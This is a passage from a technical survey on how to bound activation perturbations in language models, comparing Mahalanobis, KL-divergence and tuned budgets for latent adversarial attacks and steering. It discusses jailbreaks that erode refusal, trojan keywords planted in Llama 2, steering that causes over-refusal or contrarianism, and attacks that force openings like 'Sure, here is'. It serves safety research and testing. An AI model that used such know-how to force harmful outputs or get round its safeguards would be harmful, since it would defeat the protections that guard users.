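The simplest correction is to divide each coordinate of the perturbation by that coordinate's standard deviation σ on ordinary text, and to bound the length of the result:

√((δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + …) ≤ ε

If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another has 0.1, a plain L2 budget of 1 allows a push of length 1 along either. That push is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first coordinate, which is well within normal variation, but ten standard deviations along the second, much further than an ordinary prompt would move it. The scaled budget with ε = 1 allows a push of up to 10 along the first coordinate but only 0.1 along the second, so the ball becomes an ellipse a hundred times longer than it is wide.

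Scaling each coordinate separately ignores the fact that coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. They nearly always rise and fall together, so a push of length 1 that raises both equally is only 0.7 deviations in its own direction. A push of the same length that raises one and lowers the other is ten deviations. The per-coordinate formula gives both a size of 1. The *Mahalanobis length* separates them by using the full covariance matrix Σ, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together:

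√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Researchers usually compute Mahalanobis distance by *whitening*. They rotate the coordinate axes to align with the directions in which activations vary independently, then divide each new coordinate by its standard deviation. An attacker can search inside an ordinary ball in the whitened space and convert the result back before adding it to the activation. Neither the engineer's tenfold rescaling nor the rotation affects a Mahalanobis budget, whereas the rotation does affect a per-coordinate budget.

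Estimating the covariance is difficult. With 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer sample activations than coordinates, some directions show no variation and the inverse doesn't exist. Even with more data, the smallest variances are hard to estimate, and the inverse gives the most weight to the directions that have them. The sample also has to suit the token position being perturbed. A start marker that opens every prompt has the same activation each time because no text comes before it, so any push there is infinitely large in these units.

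The choice of ε also remains open. In 4,096 whitened coordinates, a typical activation lies about 64 units from the mean, because it is about one standard deviation away in each coordinate. A budget of 1 is therefore small relative to normal variation, but a budget of 64 lets an attacker move an activation 64 standard deviations in a single direction.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* estimates how activations vary within each class of prompts, but uses this estimate only to choose a steering direction. It still sets the steering strength as a fraction of each token's norm.

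### A working limit on distance

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use Mahalanobis distance to set the steering strength. They limit where the activation ends up rather than how far it moves, so the size of the permitted push depends on where the activation starts.

1. Collect activations at the last token of prompts on which the model shows the target behavior, and of prompts on which it does not. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v.
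2. Reduce the activations to the directions with the most variance, keeping 40 percent of the total.
3. In this smaller space, measure the Mahalanobis distance of each example of the behavior from the average example. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these distances.
4. For each new activation h, find the largest coefficient α for which h + αv stays within the threshold. This only requires solving a quadratic equation. If no coefficient brings the activation inside, use the one that brings it closest.

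Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In free-text generation, it produced the target behavior in 43 to 64 percent of the replies that had lacked it, averaged over three datasets. A fixed coefficient of 1 did so in 26 to 41 percent, though its text was slightly more fluent in all six models. On refusal alone, the fixed coefficient did better in three of the six. The results suggest that a limit based on spread can allow stronger steering without ruining the text, but Vogels and colleagues did not compare it with a well-chosen fraction of the activation norm.

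This limit would also need changes before it could bound an optimized attack. Discarding 60 percent of the variance does little harm when the steering vector is fixed in advance, but an attacker who can choose any direction could push entirely within the discarded part without changing the measured distance. Keeping more of the variance would address this but bring back the estimation problem, and in the tests of Vogels and colleagues, steering worked best when they kept between 30 and 42 percent.

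### Contrast lengths and clipping

The distance between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts is a unit that is easier to compute. *FearCaut-Qwen* uses the distance between the averages for frightening and neutral images, because a push of one activation norm would be about seven times as long, which is too large.

The contrast length was also too large a unit. At one full contrast, the model's balanced accuracy on a four-way emotion task fell from 0.611 to 0.339, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The study used half a contrast for fear, but for sadness even that made the model answer "sadness" almost every time. One likely reason is that the contrast comes from the last prompt token, but the intervention is applied throughout the prompt and the reply. A difference that is natural at one token may be unusual when it appears at every token.

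Steering by the same number of contrast lengths can also damage a model's output by very different amounts. In experiments by Vogels and colleagues, a competing method steered Gemma 2 2B with an average coefficient of 0.28 on both refusal and short-sighted reward seeking, but perplexity was 18.1 on the first and 3.9 on the second. The prompts may explain some of this gap, but with a fixed coefficient of 1 the perplexities were only 6.9 and 4.3.

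For an optimized attack, a contrast length sets only the radius of the ball, so the attacker can still move the full radius in a direction where activations hardly vary.

Clipping to the range seen in a batch, as Casper and colleagues do, restricts the shape of the perturbation. A separate range for each coordinate adapts to coordinates that vary little, but if all coordinates share one range, a single massive activation makes it far too wide for the rest. The range also grows with the sample size. For a normally distributed coordinate, the largest of 100 values is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 is 3.2. Because clipping treats coordinates separately, it also allows combinations of values that never occur together.

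### Plain and normalized budgets in training

The most direct comparison of plain and scaled budgets gives this view little support. Casper and colleagues ran latent adversarial training with an ordinary norm and with a version that multiplies each coordinate of the perturbation by its standard deviation in the batch, with a minimum size so that coordinates with little variation could still move. Across an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama 2 7B, they found no clear difference in how well the trained models kept their normal performance or resisted new attacks and planted triggers.

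The result suggests that a developer who can tune ε can get similar defenses from either shape of ball. It doesn't show that a given ε is equivalent under both, because Casper and colleagues trained with many values of ε and compared the best trade-offs. They also didn't use either budget to measure a disposition, since they judged the trained models by their behavior on ordinary and adversarial inputs rather than by the smallest activation perturbation that made them fail.

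Two features of the experiment may also have hidden a difference. All the attacks used clipping, so even the plain version had a limit based on natural variation. The scaled version adjusted only for the spread of individual coordinates, so it could not be used to test whether correlations matter.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried full whitening when training Llama 2 7B to forget the Harry Potter books. They estimated the spread from activations on the original text and on a version with generic content in place of the Harry Potter content, and bounded the attacks in the whitened space. Compared with plain attacks, they report weaker forgetting but a smaller loss of general ability. The table compares training with and without attacks in each setup. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and the familiarity score measures how much the model still reveals about the books when the prompt includes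 a summary of them.

| Setup | MMLU without attacks | MMLU with attacks | Familiarity without attacks | Familiarity with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain budget | 45.6% | 43.9% | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Whitened budget | 43.2% | 44.0% | 0.130 | 0.119 |

The final MMLU scores are almost equal. Whitening seems to reduce the score less only because the model trained without attacks scored lower in that setup. Whitening cannot have caused that lower score, since there was no perturbation to whiten. Sheshadri and colleagues had also switched from training the full model to training a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter probably explains the lower score without attacks and may also explain some of the weaker forgetting.

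A cleaner test would be to run the same optimized attack under plain and whitened budgets on several models, keeping everything else fixed, and check which budget better separates models known to have a hidden disposition from those known not to. None of these studies did this.

### Whether a normal-sized push is realistic

This view is appealing largely because of the hope that a perturbation within normal variation produces an internal state the model might really enter. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this for function vectors. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They used the distance between the two prompts' activations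 at the final token as the size of a natural change.

They compared several interventions on the shuffled prompt. They scored each by how much it increased the correct answer's advantage over an alternative, as a fraction of the increase from copying the correct prompt's activations into the chosen layer and every later one.

| Intervention at one layer | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
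| Copy in the correct prompt's activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at natural size (median 2.74 and 0.78) | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at the size that worked (210.80 and 20.22) | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. A budget set at the natural size would have excluded them, and a researcher who shrank the same vectors to fit it would have concluded that the models could not be steered. But copying in the correct prompt's own activation at one layer also did almost nothing. The model may normally use information spread over other tokens and later layers, in which case even a perfectly realistic change at one site is too little. Shih and colleagues tested one task in each model, and neither task concerned a disposition.

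Natural-sized changes can work when they alter something that later layers use. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a changing state and write it down after each step. They then shifted the model's internal record of the current state by the average difference between two states and left the written text unchanged. The model continued from the altered state in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in the other, compared with about 2 percent for random edits. An optimized attack has a better chance of finding such a change than a steering vector whose direction is fixed in advance.

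The size of a "natural change" also depends on the comparison. Shuffling the examples in a prompt changes activations much less than replacing a neutral picture with a frightening one. This may partly explain why effective steering took a perturbation 26 to 77 times the size of a natural change in one study and only half the size of one in the other.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under practical assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt can produce. There are only countably many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector practically never leads from one point to another. The proof applies to steering of any size, even a billionth of a standard deviation, so it cannot help to set a budget. It also doesn't show whether some prompt could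 cause the same failure through a different activation.

A looser standard requires only that the perturbed activation lie among natural ones, but a Mahalanobis limit does not guarantee even that. In 4,096 whitened, normally distributed coordinates, a limit set at the 95th percentile of distance from the mean is about 65.2. A typical activation is at distance 64. Moving it 12 standard deviations in a direction where it was average raises that distance only to about 65.1, which is within the limit, even though a change that large would be extraordinary on its own.

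Natural activations may also lie on a curve, with empty space in the middle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop in the order of the week. When they moved an activation along the loop, the model's answer changed smoothly from one day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line between two days, probability jumped between days that were not neighbors, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

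The center of such a loop has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so by this measure it is more typical than any of the real activations around it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) makes a related simplification by assuming that a larger steering coefficient takes activations further from the natural set and steadily reduces the model's ability. But a straight line between two days leaves the natural set and then returns to it.

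Distance along the curve might be a better unit. For months, its correlation with the corresponding distance between the model's output distributions was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for straight-line distance. For ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. However, Wurgaft and colleagues could fit the curve through the right points because months and ages have a known order, and honesty and refusal have no obvious equivalent. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curved surface from activations without labels, but still evaluates the result using "naturalness energy", Wurgaft and colleagues' measure of how far the model's outputs stray from plausible ones.

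## The view that a perturbation should be measured by its effect on outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues judged distances along their curves partly by how well they matched changes in the model's answers. One could use the change in answers directly as the unit, so that two perturbations are equal if they change the model's predictions equally, whatever their lengths. Unlike an activation norm, a probability means the same thing in any model. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the perturbation, measured in nats. If the probabilities of two tokens shift from 50–50 to 60–40, the divergence is 0.02 nats.

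### From a push to a change in predictions

A model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores z into probabilities p. If a push δ changes the logits by Δ, the divergence is exactly

KL(p ‖ p′) = A(z + Δ) − A(z) − Σ pᵢΔᵢ, where A(z) = log Σ exp(zᵢ)

The slope of A at z is p itself, so the first-order part of A(z + Δ) − A(z) cancels the last term. The largest part left for a small push comes from the curvature of A, which is the matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, the *Fisher matrix* of the output distribution. A small push changes the logits by about Jδ, where the Jacobian J records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. Substituting Jδ for Δ gives

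KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that ΔᵀFΔ is the variance of the logit change across tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore produces no KL divergence in the output distribution. Raising one logit by 0.2 produces a divergence of 0.005 nats if the token's probability was one half, but 0.00002 nats if it was one in a thousand.

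The eigenvalues of JᵀFJ measure how sensitive the predictions are to pushes in different directions. If the eigenvalue is 4 in one direction and 0.04 in another, a push of length 0.1 produces a KL divergence of ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats in the first direction and 0.0002 nats in the second. A length budget treats these pushes as equal, although the first changes the predictions a hundred times as much. A KL budget of 0.02 nats allows a length of 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

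The permitted region is an ellipse, as it was for budgets based on natural variation, but its shape now depends on how later layers transform a perturbation. The engineer's tenfold rescaling doesn't affect the region, because J shrinks to a tenth of its size when activations become ten times as long.

### Measuring sensitivity in real models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, computed JᵀFJ for intermediate layers and used it to choose steering directions. GPT-2 Small has only 768 coordinates per activation, so they could calculate the matrix exactly. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B that would have taken thousands of passes through the model at every step. They instead computed the product of the matrix with one vector v at a time:

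1. Move the activation a tiny distance forward and then backward along v, run the remaining layers both times, and take the difference between the results.
2. Multiply this difference by the Fisher matrix, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens.
3. Run one backward pass to carry the result back to the original layer.

After 140 such products, they kept the 50 most sensitive directions. Sensitivity was very uneven across directions. In GPT-2 Small, the effective number of directions that shared it was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In the larger models, the effective number was between three and six out of 4,096, although this count covers only the 50 directions they kept.

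The steering task was to change a verb form, for example from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". For each prompt, Wang and colleagues looked for the push that would make this change while moving the predictions as little as possible. They recomputed the direction as the activation moved, for up to 30 steps. They then removed these verb forms from the vocabulary, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and computed the KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering. This *off-target divergence* measures how much steering disturbed everything except the intended change.

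They compared FishBack with five other methods at the same level of success on the verb. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds an ordinary steering vector, and ActAdd builds one from a single pair of prompts. Inference-time intervention (ITI) takes its directions from classifiers trained on parts of the attention step. ReFT trains an intervention, and Representation Surgery fits a transformation to the activations. The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target divergence to FishBack's, for all four tested layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

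| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack with ordinary length in place of the matrix | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row isolates the contribution of the matrix, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. That contribution is modest in GPT-2 Small, so much of the advantage over ActAdd there must come from fitting the direction to each prompt. The comparisons include only cases where both methods reached the target. ActAdd reached 13 percent of its targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, and FishBack without the matrix reached 23 to 36 percent in Qwen.

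The advantage nearly vanished in the deepest layers tested in the larger models, about three quarters of the way through. Only one of 18 comparisons was statistically significant at layer 24 of Llama, and two of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen. In GPT-2 Small, all 18 were significant at the deepest layer tested. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in the larger models to sensitivity becoming more even with depth, which leaves less to gain from correcting for differences in sensitivity. Their measurements fit this explanation for Qwen, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest retained eigenvalue fell from 18,000 at layer 18 to 2,900 at layer 27. In Llama, the ratio hardly changed between layers 16 and 24 (4,000 and 3,900), yet the number of significant comparisons fell from ten to one, so something other than the evenness of the eigenvalues probably matters too.

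FishBack provides stronger evidence that the formula finds a good direction than that its KL values are accurate. In a small artificial model, Wang and colleagues calculated the radius within which the formula's KL value is guaranteed to be accurate. Their median steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than that radius, but the direction remained almost identical to the best one. The guarantee is conservative, so the values may have been more accurate than it suggests. Any error in them matters for setting a budget but not for steering, which only requires a good direction.

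### Controls with equal disturbance

A researcher can avoid the formula by measuring the KL divergence after a push and adjusting the push until the divergence reaches a chosen value. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) does this to make random controls fairer. The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If five of 4,096 directions shared all of a model's sensitivity equally, a typical random push would need to be about 29 times as long as a push within those five to change the predictions as much. A steering vector that outperforms a random vector of the same length may therefore do so only because it points in a direction to which the model is sensitive.

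Luo and colleagues set aside a collection of neutral prompts, separate from the questions about the behavior. For the steering vector and for every control, they search for the coefficient at which the average divergence on the neutral prompts, over a horizon of 16 tokens, lies between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. They fix these coefficients before they look at any behavior scores. For a small push along v with average divergence κ, the expected change in a behavior score s is

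Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀGv)

where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest and G is the matrix JᵀFJ averaged over the neutral prompts. Fixing κ leaves the effect to depend on how well v lines up with the behavior, relative to how much it disturbs everything else.

They applied the method to a steering vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3 14B and compared it with three kinds of control directions, 320 of each. Fully random directions had 26.5 percent of the steering vector's effect on average. None of them matched it, and no direction drawn from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most did either. The third kind used the same contrasting examples as the steering vector but flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random, and four of these had a larger effect than the steering vector.

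Those four directions were close to the steering vector, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. A quarter of the sign-flipped controls had a cosine of at least 0.5, which made them partial copies of the vector they were supposed to test. Luo and colleagues say this overlap doesn't invalidate the statistical test but limits what the comparison can establish, and they recommend publishing the cosines. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73 percent of the effect. Beating random directions at equal KL therefore shows that direction matters, but not that any one direction is special.

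Luo and colleagues conclude that matching KL "fixes an operating point rather than a dose". Divergence grew with the square of the coefficient, as the formula implies, but the effect on behavior did not stay proportional to √κ. So although the formula predicts exactly twice the effect at 0.4 nats as at 0.1, the result at 0.4 cannot be found by scaling up the result at 0.1. The researchers also found no common budget in an exploratory sweep of 2,196 settings.

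Entesari and colleagues use KL as a penalty instead of a target. Their method adds a separate vector at each position of the reply, just before the model computes its logits, and adjusts these vectors to raise a reward minus a penalty based on the Fisher formula. A push that disturbs many predictions must therefore raise the reward more to offset its penalty. The method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. However, the penalty doesn't cap the disturbance, because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty.

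When a perturbation δ is added just before the final matrix, the KL divergence at one token can never exceed ½σ²‖δ‖², where σ is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. A budget on the length of δ therefore guarantees a KL budget, though perhaps a very loose one. This guarantee covers only a single token's prediction. Over a whole reply the divergences add up, and a changed early token also changes the text from which the model predicts later ones.

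### Plateaus, jumps and saturation

The local formula assumes that the effect on the output grows smoothly with distance from the original activation, but trained models often respond more abruptly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the activation after the first layer from one prompt's to another's and recorded the output along the way. The output stayed nearly constant over a wide region, then changed sharply at a boundary. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

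On a plateau, the formula can badly underestimate the effect of a larger push. Suppose a push of length 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats. The formula predicts 0.02 nats at length 1, but if there is a boundary at 0.8, the model may be giving a different answer by then. Measuring the divergence directly would reveal the jump. It would also show that a slight change in the coefficient can move the divergence from far below the budget to far above it, so some KL values may be hard to hit on a single prompt.

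Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the edge of the plateau is at least elliptical, as a formula of this kind implies. They rotated activations at an early layer of six models toward various directions, without changing their length, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. They then rotated activations toward mixtures of two directions. The exponent that describes the boundary, which is 2 for an ellipse, was about 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as male and female or rich and poor, and about 2 for random directions.

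The difference has a modest practical effect. With an exponent of 2.3, a perturbation that evenly mixes two equally sensitive directions must be about 5 percent larger than one along either direction alone to leave the plateau. Sensitivity varied much more between individual directions, by up to 70-fold when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response by KL. An ellipse can accommodate that range, so the plateau's sudden edge is a bigger problem for the local formula than the slightly wrong shape.

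The formula also fails for very large pushes, because the logits level off. In the notation of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the vector that reaches the final normalization is h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the later layers' response. Normalization keeps R(α) bounded, so αv dwarfs the other two terms when α is large enough. The final normalization removes the vector's length, so the logits approach a limit that depends only on the direction of v. The model then makes the same prediction after every prompt.

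The paper also proves, for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, that the loss rises with α² near zero, with a coefficient equal to half a variance of logit changes, as in the KL formula. In experiments on language models of widely different sizes, the loss was U-shaped around zero and flat at large strengths. On the flat part, KL barely changes when a perturbation is made ten times as long, but perturbations this large would exceed any sensible budget.

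Between the two extremes, KL can grow more slowly than the formula implies. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) steered a model from one US state toward another and found that KL rose almost linearly as the steering multiplier went from 5 to 20. For Kansas to Oklahoma, the fitted line rises from 9.9 nats to 14.6. If KL had grown with the square of the multiplier, it would have risen sixteenfold, from 9.9 to 158. Each line is fitted to only three multipliers, but that is enough to rule out an increase that large.

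In the simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak as α grows and then falls, and the same pattern appeared in the experiments. A test that scores a disposition by the probability of one reply can therefore show a stronger effect at a moderate α than at a high one.

Flat directions cause a different problem for optimized attacks. In GPT-2 Small, the largest eigenvalue of JᵀFJ is tens of millions of times the smallest. If the largest is 4 and another is ten million times smaller, then with a budget of 0.02 nats the formula allows a perturbation of length 0.1 in the first direction and 316 in the second. The formula is a local approximation and can't be trusted at that distance. An attack that searches the whole ellipse therefore also needs a limit on length, or a direct measurement of the divergence after each step.

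### What equal divergence can hide

Very different interventions can produce similar KL divergences. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), halving an early activation's components in thousands of dimensions produced a divergence of 0.047 nats, and randomizing its direction within a subspace of about four dimensions produced 0.052 nats. The paper notes that a measurement from a single pass captures the immediate change in the prediction but not how the model behaves over longer text.

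Divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) reports changes in the ranking of off-target tokens alongside KL, because the ranking can change while the divergence stays low. If two tokens with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 swap probabilities, the divergence is 0.00007 nats, less than a thousandth of the budget that Luo and colleagues use. Rare tokens matter for dispositions because the first word of a harmful reply may be very unlikely in a model that normally refuses.

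The order of the two distributions also matters. KL is nearly the same in both directions for small pushes, but not for larger ones. Suppose a push raises the probability of opening with "Sure" from 0.1 percent to 5 percent and scales down all other tokens in proportion. The divergence is 0.046 nats with the original distribution first, as Luo and colleagues compute it, and 0.148 nats with the steered distribution first, as Entesari and colleagues do. A KL budget that doesn't specify the order is therefore ambiguous by a factor of about three in this example. An average KL is ambiguous too, since 0.1 nats can mean a slight disturbance on every prompt or 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred. The second case can occur in practice because of plateaus and jumps.

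### Whether the measure is circular

The disposition under test is itself a pattern in the model's outputs, so a budget on output change may decide the result in advance. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request 99 percent of the time. If the budget limits the change in the distribution of its replies to that request to 0.1 nats of KL divergence, the model will still refuse at least 87 percent of the time under any allowed perturbation. This bound follows from the definition of KL divergence and holds whether the disposition is robust or fragile, so a test with this budget could not distinguish the two.

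The natural reply is to measure the disturbance elsewhere. Luo and colleagues measure it on neutral prompts, so the budget does not directly limit how much the behavior can change. Wang and colleagues keep the original prompts but leave out the tokens that express the intended change. This is practical for verb endings, where the tokens can be listed, but no such list exists for honesty or flattery.

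Measuring on neutral prompts works for a steering vector, because a researcher can add the same vector to any prompt. It also works for perturbations that many prompts share, such as those of Che and colleagues. But an attack like that of Jiang and colleagues is specific to one prompt, and there is no obvious way to apply it to a neutral prompt with different words and a different length. One could average JᵀFJ over neutral prompts and use the resulting ellipse to bound the attack at each token, but the budget would then rely on the local formula again, which gives poor estimates near a boundary.

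The choice of neutral prompts is a further difficulty, since a push may have little effect on ordinary text but a large effect in situations related to the disposition. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) provides evidence of this from attempts to stop models from refusing harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to four models. Each method's training examples included refusals of harmful requests, so that the models would learn to keep refusing those. They then tested fluency, general knowledge, school mathematics, and refusal of harmful requests with and without *jailbreaks*, which are texts added to get around a model's safeguards.

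The general checks mostly showed no significant change, and refusal of plain harmful requests largely held up. With jailbreaks, the safety score fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 percentage points. For one method on Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge and mathematics scores rose by 3 and 6 points and safety on plain harmful requests fell by 3, but safety under jailbreaks fell from 55 to 32 percent. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that made the model more likely to answer harmless requests also made it more likely to answer harmful requests with a jailbreak.

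They did not measure KL on neutral prompts, which may be more sensitive than a benchmark score. But neutral prompts contain no jailbreaks, so even a sensitive measurement on them would not test how the model responds to one. Cruder limits on output damage, such as a cap on benchmark loss, have the same gap. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, for example, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) choose the layer and strength that most improve a trait while keeping the text at least 90 percent as coherent as the unsteered model's. That limit does not rule out harmful outputs, because a model can write coherent instructions for something it should have refused.

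Luo and colleagues found a related side effect even with KL matched on neutral prompts. They tested steering against sycophancy with users who were wrong about a fact and with users who were right, using two models (Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek V2 Lite) and two scoring methods. In all four cases, the steering vector raised the score for correcting mistaken users, but in three it also lowered the score for supporting users who were right. That looks more like a tendency to contradict people than like honesty, and the neutral prompts did not reveal it.

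If the reference prompts included jailbreaks and prompts in which the user is right, the budget would cover these effects. But resisting jailbreaks is part of a disposition to refuse, and agreeing with users who are right is part of what distinguishes honesty from contrariness. The more closely the reference prompts relate to the disposition being tested, the more the budget restricts the change that the test is meant to detect.

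## The view that a budget is a tuning setting, justified only by what it predicts

The three views described so far are attempts to find a unit in which one value of ε would mean the same thing in every model. A sceptic can answer that no such unit exists and that ε is a setting like any other. The only good reason to prefer one value would then be that it leads to useful results, such as a better defense or a correct prediction of a model's behavior.

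### Budgets chosen by trial

Casper and colleagues came close to this position in 2024 when they conceded that they could not easily select a perturbation's size "in a principled way". Instead, they plotted ordinary performance against robustness so that a developer could pick a trade-off and use the ε that had produced it. Later that year, Sheshadri and colleagues used sweeps to choose the bounds in all their experiments, and found that perturbation size, dataset and layers all influenced the results.

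A poor setting could do harm. Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in Llama 2 7B, each a keyword that makes the model print a fixed nonsense string, then trained the model on clean text while perturbing it. Under some settings, this strengthened the model's response to the keywords. This also happened with random perturbations and attacks on the input embeddings, so latent attacks were not the only cause. Developers therefore can't assume that any amount of adversarial training is better than none.

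A July 2026 sweep by Merzouk and colleagues suggests that the budget need not be chosen so precisely. They trained models on 66 statements about personality, such as "I insult people". The attacker pushed the model to agree with each statement, while training taught it to disagree. They then measured how often the trained model complied with harmful requests, which were not used in training. In Qwen3-8B, compliance fell steadily as ε grew, with clearly diminishing returns beyond ε = 1. They chose ε = 6, arguing that a value so far along the plateau needs no fine adjustment and can be reused in other models.

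The reported sweep results cover only attack success, so the plateau is known only for that outcome. At ε = 6, the trained model refused 66 percent of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, compared with 53 percent before training. If needless refusals keep rising after the benefit levels off, the best ε would be close to 1.

The radius of 6 also worked in Mistral 7B, where eight training steps cut the success rate of six kinds of attack by an average of 82 percent, although a third of plain harmful requests still succeeded. Merzouk and colleagues describe no sweep on Mistral or Llama, so in those models 6 may lie on the plateau or on the slope before it. Typical vector lengths differ between these models, as they did for the function vectors described earlier, so a sceptic who wants to reuse a tuned value in a new model still needs a unit to express it in.

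### Training and measurement

In training, a developer can tune the budget ε by testing the trained model with prompts, because that test is scored the same way whether ε was 1 or 6. In a measurement, the model passes if the attack fails within ε, so whoever sets ε can decide the result.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, give an example from fine-tuning attacks, which retrain the model instead of perturbing its activations. They tested a defense called Booster on Qwen3-8B and scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. Against an attacker limited to 64 training steps and data that was 2 percent harmful, the defense reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a stronger attacker, the same defended model scored at least 0.82. Whether the model looks robust or defenseless therefore depends on the limits set on the attacker.

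Reporting the failure rate at many values of ε avoids the choice of a single budget, but it doesn't always settle which model is safer. Suppose one model fails on 20 percent of prompts at ε = 1 and 40 percent at ε = 4, while another fails on 5 percent at ε = 1 and 90 percent at ε = 4. Choosing between them requires a reason to care more about one value of ε than the other. For a sceptic, that reason has to be predictive, so the right ε is the one at which failures under perturbation best match failures that matter for some other reason, usually those that real inputs can cause.

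### Forcing and eliciting

Fort measured directly how much output an attacker can force, whatever the model's disposition. For each trial he drew a random context and a random string of target tokens, then searched for a change to the activations of the first few tokens that would make the model print the target exactly. A model has no disposition to print random strings, so every success was a case of forcing. The longest target that the attack could force half the time followed a simple relation:

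t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of coordinates the attacker may change in each, and n is the number of contexts in which one perturbation must work, each with its own target. The *attack multiplier* κ is a constant that Fort measured for each model. In Pythia 1.4B it is about 128. An attacker who fully controls one token's activation can therefore force about 128 tokens, and one who controls a quarter of its coordinates can force about 32. A single perturbation that must work in four contexts can also force about 32 tokens in each.

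Fort also expressed the result in bits. An activation of d coordinates, each stored in p bits, gives the attacker dp bits to set, and each forced token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂V bits to specify. The *attack resistance* χ is the number of bits the attacker must control for each bit of output:

χ = dp / (κ · log₂V)

| Model | Activation width | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
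|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories 33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort concludes that κ grows in proportion to activation width, since χ stays between 15 and 25 throughout the Pythia family. The rule is only approximate. Pythia 2.8B is wider than Pythia 1.4B but has a smaller multiplier. Training evidently matters too, since Phi-1.5 has almost twice the multiplier of Phi-1 at the same width and size.

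Prompts give an attacker far less control than activations do. In Pythia 70M, an attacker who could only replace input tokens needed about eight of them to force one output token, while an attacker who could change one token's activation could force 24, a difference of about 200-fold per token. Putting 2,000 random tokens in between offered little protection, since the attacker could still control about eight output tokens through one token's activation.

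Many tests of refusal count an attack as promising once the model opens with a phrase like "Sure, here is", which is about four tokens long. By Fort's relation, an attacker could force an opening of that length in Pythia 1.4B by controlling about 3 percent of one token's activation coordinates.

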